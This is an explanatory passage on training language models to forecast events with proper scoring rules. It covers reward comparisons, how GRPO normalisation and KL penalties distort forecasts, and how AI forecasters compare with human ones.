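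The system, AlphaBet, trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from Polymarket, with forecasts at several dates before each event resolved. On later events in a test called Forecast-Dojo, the model's Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on the original scale from 0 to 2. Assigning every option the same probability gives a loss of 0.771. Training on one date per event reduced the loss only to 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, though training on several dates also gave the model almost four times as many different forecasting tasks.

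To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that each version had retrieved and gave them to both versions. The table shows the resulting Brier losses.

| Forecaster | Articles found by the original model | Articles found by the trained model | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles lowered the loss by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles lowered it by about 0.06. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra also forecast slightly better with the articles the trained model chose, so the benefit was not specific to that model. The experiment measures how training changed the two gaps, but the size of what remains of each cannot be measured because q and h are unknown.

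### One model, five proper rewards

All strictly proper scores have the same best forecast, but they can lead to different forecasts if training stops before reaching it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with five rewards. They used 7,076 questions about news events for training and 965 for testing, with 7 to 90 days between forecast and outcome. Each run had 200 steps of 32 questions, less than one pass through the training set, and the model answered each question eight times.

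Three of the rewards were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The other two came from the family of Buja and colleagues, in which two parameters determine the weight on each decision threshold. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, with a peak at 12.5%. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight on thresholds near 50%, and its weight at 10% is about 1/1,300 of its weight at 50%.

Each model answered every test question five times, and the researchers scored all the answers. Discrimination, the last accuracy measure in the table, is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't.

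| Reward in training | Brier loss | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | **−0.5132** | **0.0434** | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | **0.751** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
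| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Because 28.5% of the test events happened, a constant forecast of 28.5% would have had a Brier loss of 0.204 and a logarithmic score of −0.598. The original model did somewhat better than this constant forecast, and training with the logarithmic or Brier score roughly doubled its advantage in Brier loss. The improvement over the original model is well established for these test questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.012 to 0.030 for the logarithmic reward.

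The differences between rewards are much less certain, because the main comparison used one training run for each. Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier conditions with three random seeds. The average Brier loss was then 0.1651 after logarithmic training and 0.1662 after Brier training, which reverses the order in the table. The three logarithmic runs alone ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670. Average calibration error was still lower after logarithmic training, at 0.043 against 0.066, but the worst logarithmic run had a larger error than the best Brier run.

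Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model that divides forecasting errors into bias (probabilities that are too high or too low overall), noise (variation unrelated to the outcomes) and lack of information. In the repeated runs, the forecasts contained more information after Brier training and had less bias and noise after logarithmic training. This division depends on the assumption that the forecasts come from hidden, normally distributed signals. Discrimination, a more direct measure of how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not, averaged 0.7395 for both rewards.

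Beta(8,8) had the worst results of the five rewards, as one might expect from its weights. Most of the events did not happen, so many good forecasts are low, and this reward barely distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%. But it also produced the longest answers, and the researchers used the same training settings for every reward, so a reward could have done worse because those settings suited it less. The study covers one model and one kind of question. Three of its five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions, and the company has an interest in showing that this kind of training works.

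### Changes that alter the incentive

Standard GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This looks like a harmless change of scale, but the scale depends on the outcome. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and a model gives two answers, 0.69 and 0.71. If it rains, their Brier scores are 0.006 below and above the group's average. If it stays dry, 0.69 is 0.014 above the average and 0.71 is 0.014 below. The answer of 0.71 therefore has an expected advantage of

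0.7 × 0.006 − 0.3 × 0.014 = 0

so training has no reason to move the forecast. The standard deviation is 0.006 on wet days and 0.014 on dry ones. After dividing by it, every advantage is 1 or −1, and the answer of 0.71 has an expected advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training then raises the forecast, and it would do the same from 0.8 or 0.9.

When the answers in a group are close together, this happens with every smooth strictly proper rule. The division removes the difference in size between the penalty for being wrong and the reward for being right, which is what stops forecasters from exaggerating. What remains is equivalent to the linear score. Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec showed in 2025 that dividing by the standard deviation can make a model overconfident about yes-or-no events. For more than two outcomes and large groups, Ye and colleagues prove that the training update aims at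 altered probabilities proportional to

hᵢ/(σᵢ + ε)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the scores if outcome i occurs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if all the σᵢ are equal. Depending on their values, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

Ye and colleagues then trained models with and without the division, using both the Brier and the logarithmic score. With the division, both scores got steadily worse during training, mainly because calibration declined as the forecasts became too extreme. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model favored the right outcome, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem. Subtracting the group's average does not cause this problem, because on average it only shrinks the update by a constant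 factor.

Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to preserve its general abilities and keep it from exploiting flaws in the reward. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of answers. If the answer is just a reported probability r, the best new distribution is proportional to

(old probability of r) × e^(S(r, q)/β)

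Suppose the starting model's reports are roughly normal around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the event's true chance is 0.7. With the Brier score and a penalty weight of β = 0.01, the new reports center on 0.633, a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.7. More training data does not remove this error, because reports centered on 0.633 are now optimal. Turtel and colleagues therefore left out both the penalty and the division by the standard deviation.

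They kept every probability between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the logarithmic penalty to about 6.9 nats. This rules out an honest forecast of one in a million, so the rule is strictly proper only for beliefs inside that range.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

By late 2026, the best AI systems had caught up with skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equaled or beat the best people on the benchmark ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. Most of these systems came from specialized companies, and Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

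In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in a series of tournaments run by Metaculus. By the spring of 2026, the professionals' lead had shrunk to 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. According to Metaculus, that round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval* findings report that most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. If recalibration improves their scores, the models' raw forecasts were still not calibrated.

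Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that ForecastBench shows parity. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer. It objects that some of the benchmark's questions can be answered largely from sports or climate records, and that a system that can see betting prices may just copy them. Proper scores can't settle the complaint about copying, because they reward an accurate probability however the forecaster obtained it, so a system that copies a good market price scores well without adding any information. AlphaBet, which uses a much smaller model than the leading systems, had an average logarithmic score 0.40 nats worse than the crowd's on the same events.

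AI systems are less reliable on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. In a test about a year before Alexander's article, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and the researchers Alexander interviewed thought they still trailed the best people. Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. The log loss on that forecast is about 3 nats, but a single event cannot show that 5% was wrong. However, Alexander reports that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and well-calibrated forecasts would rarely miss in the same direction year after year.
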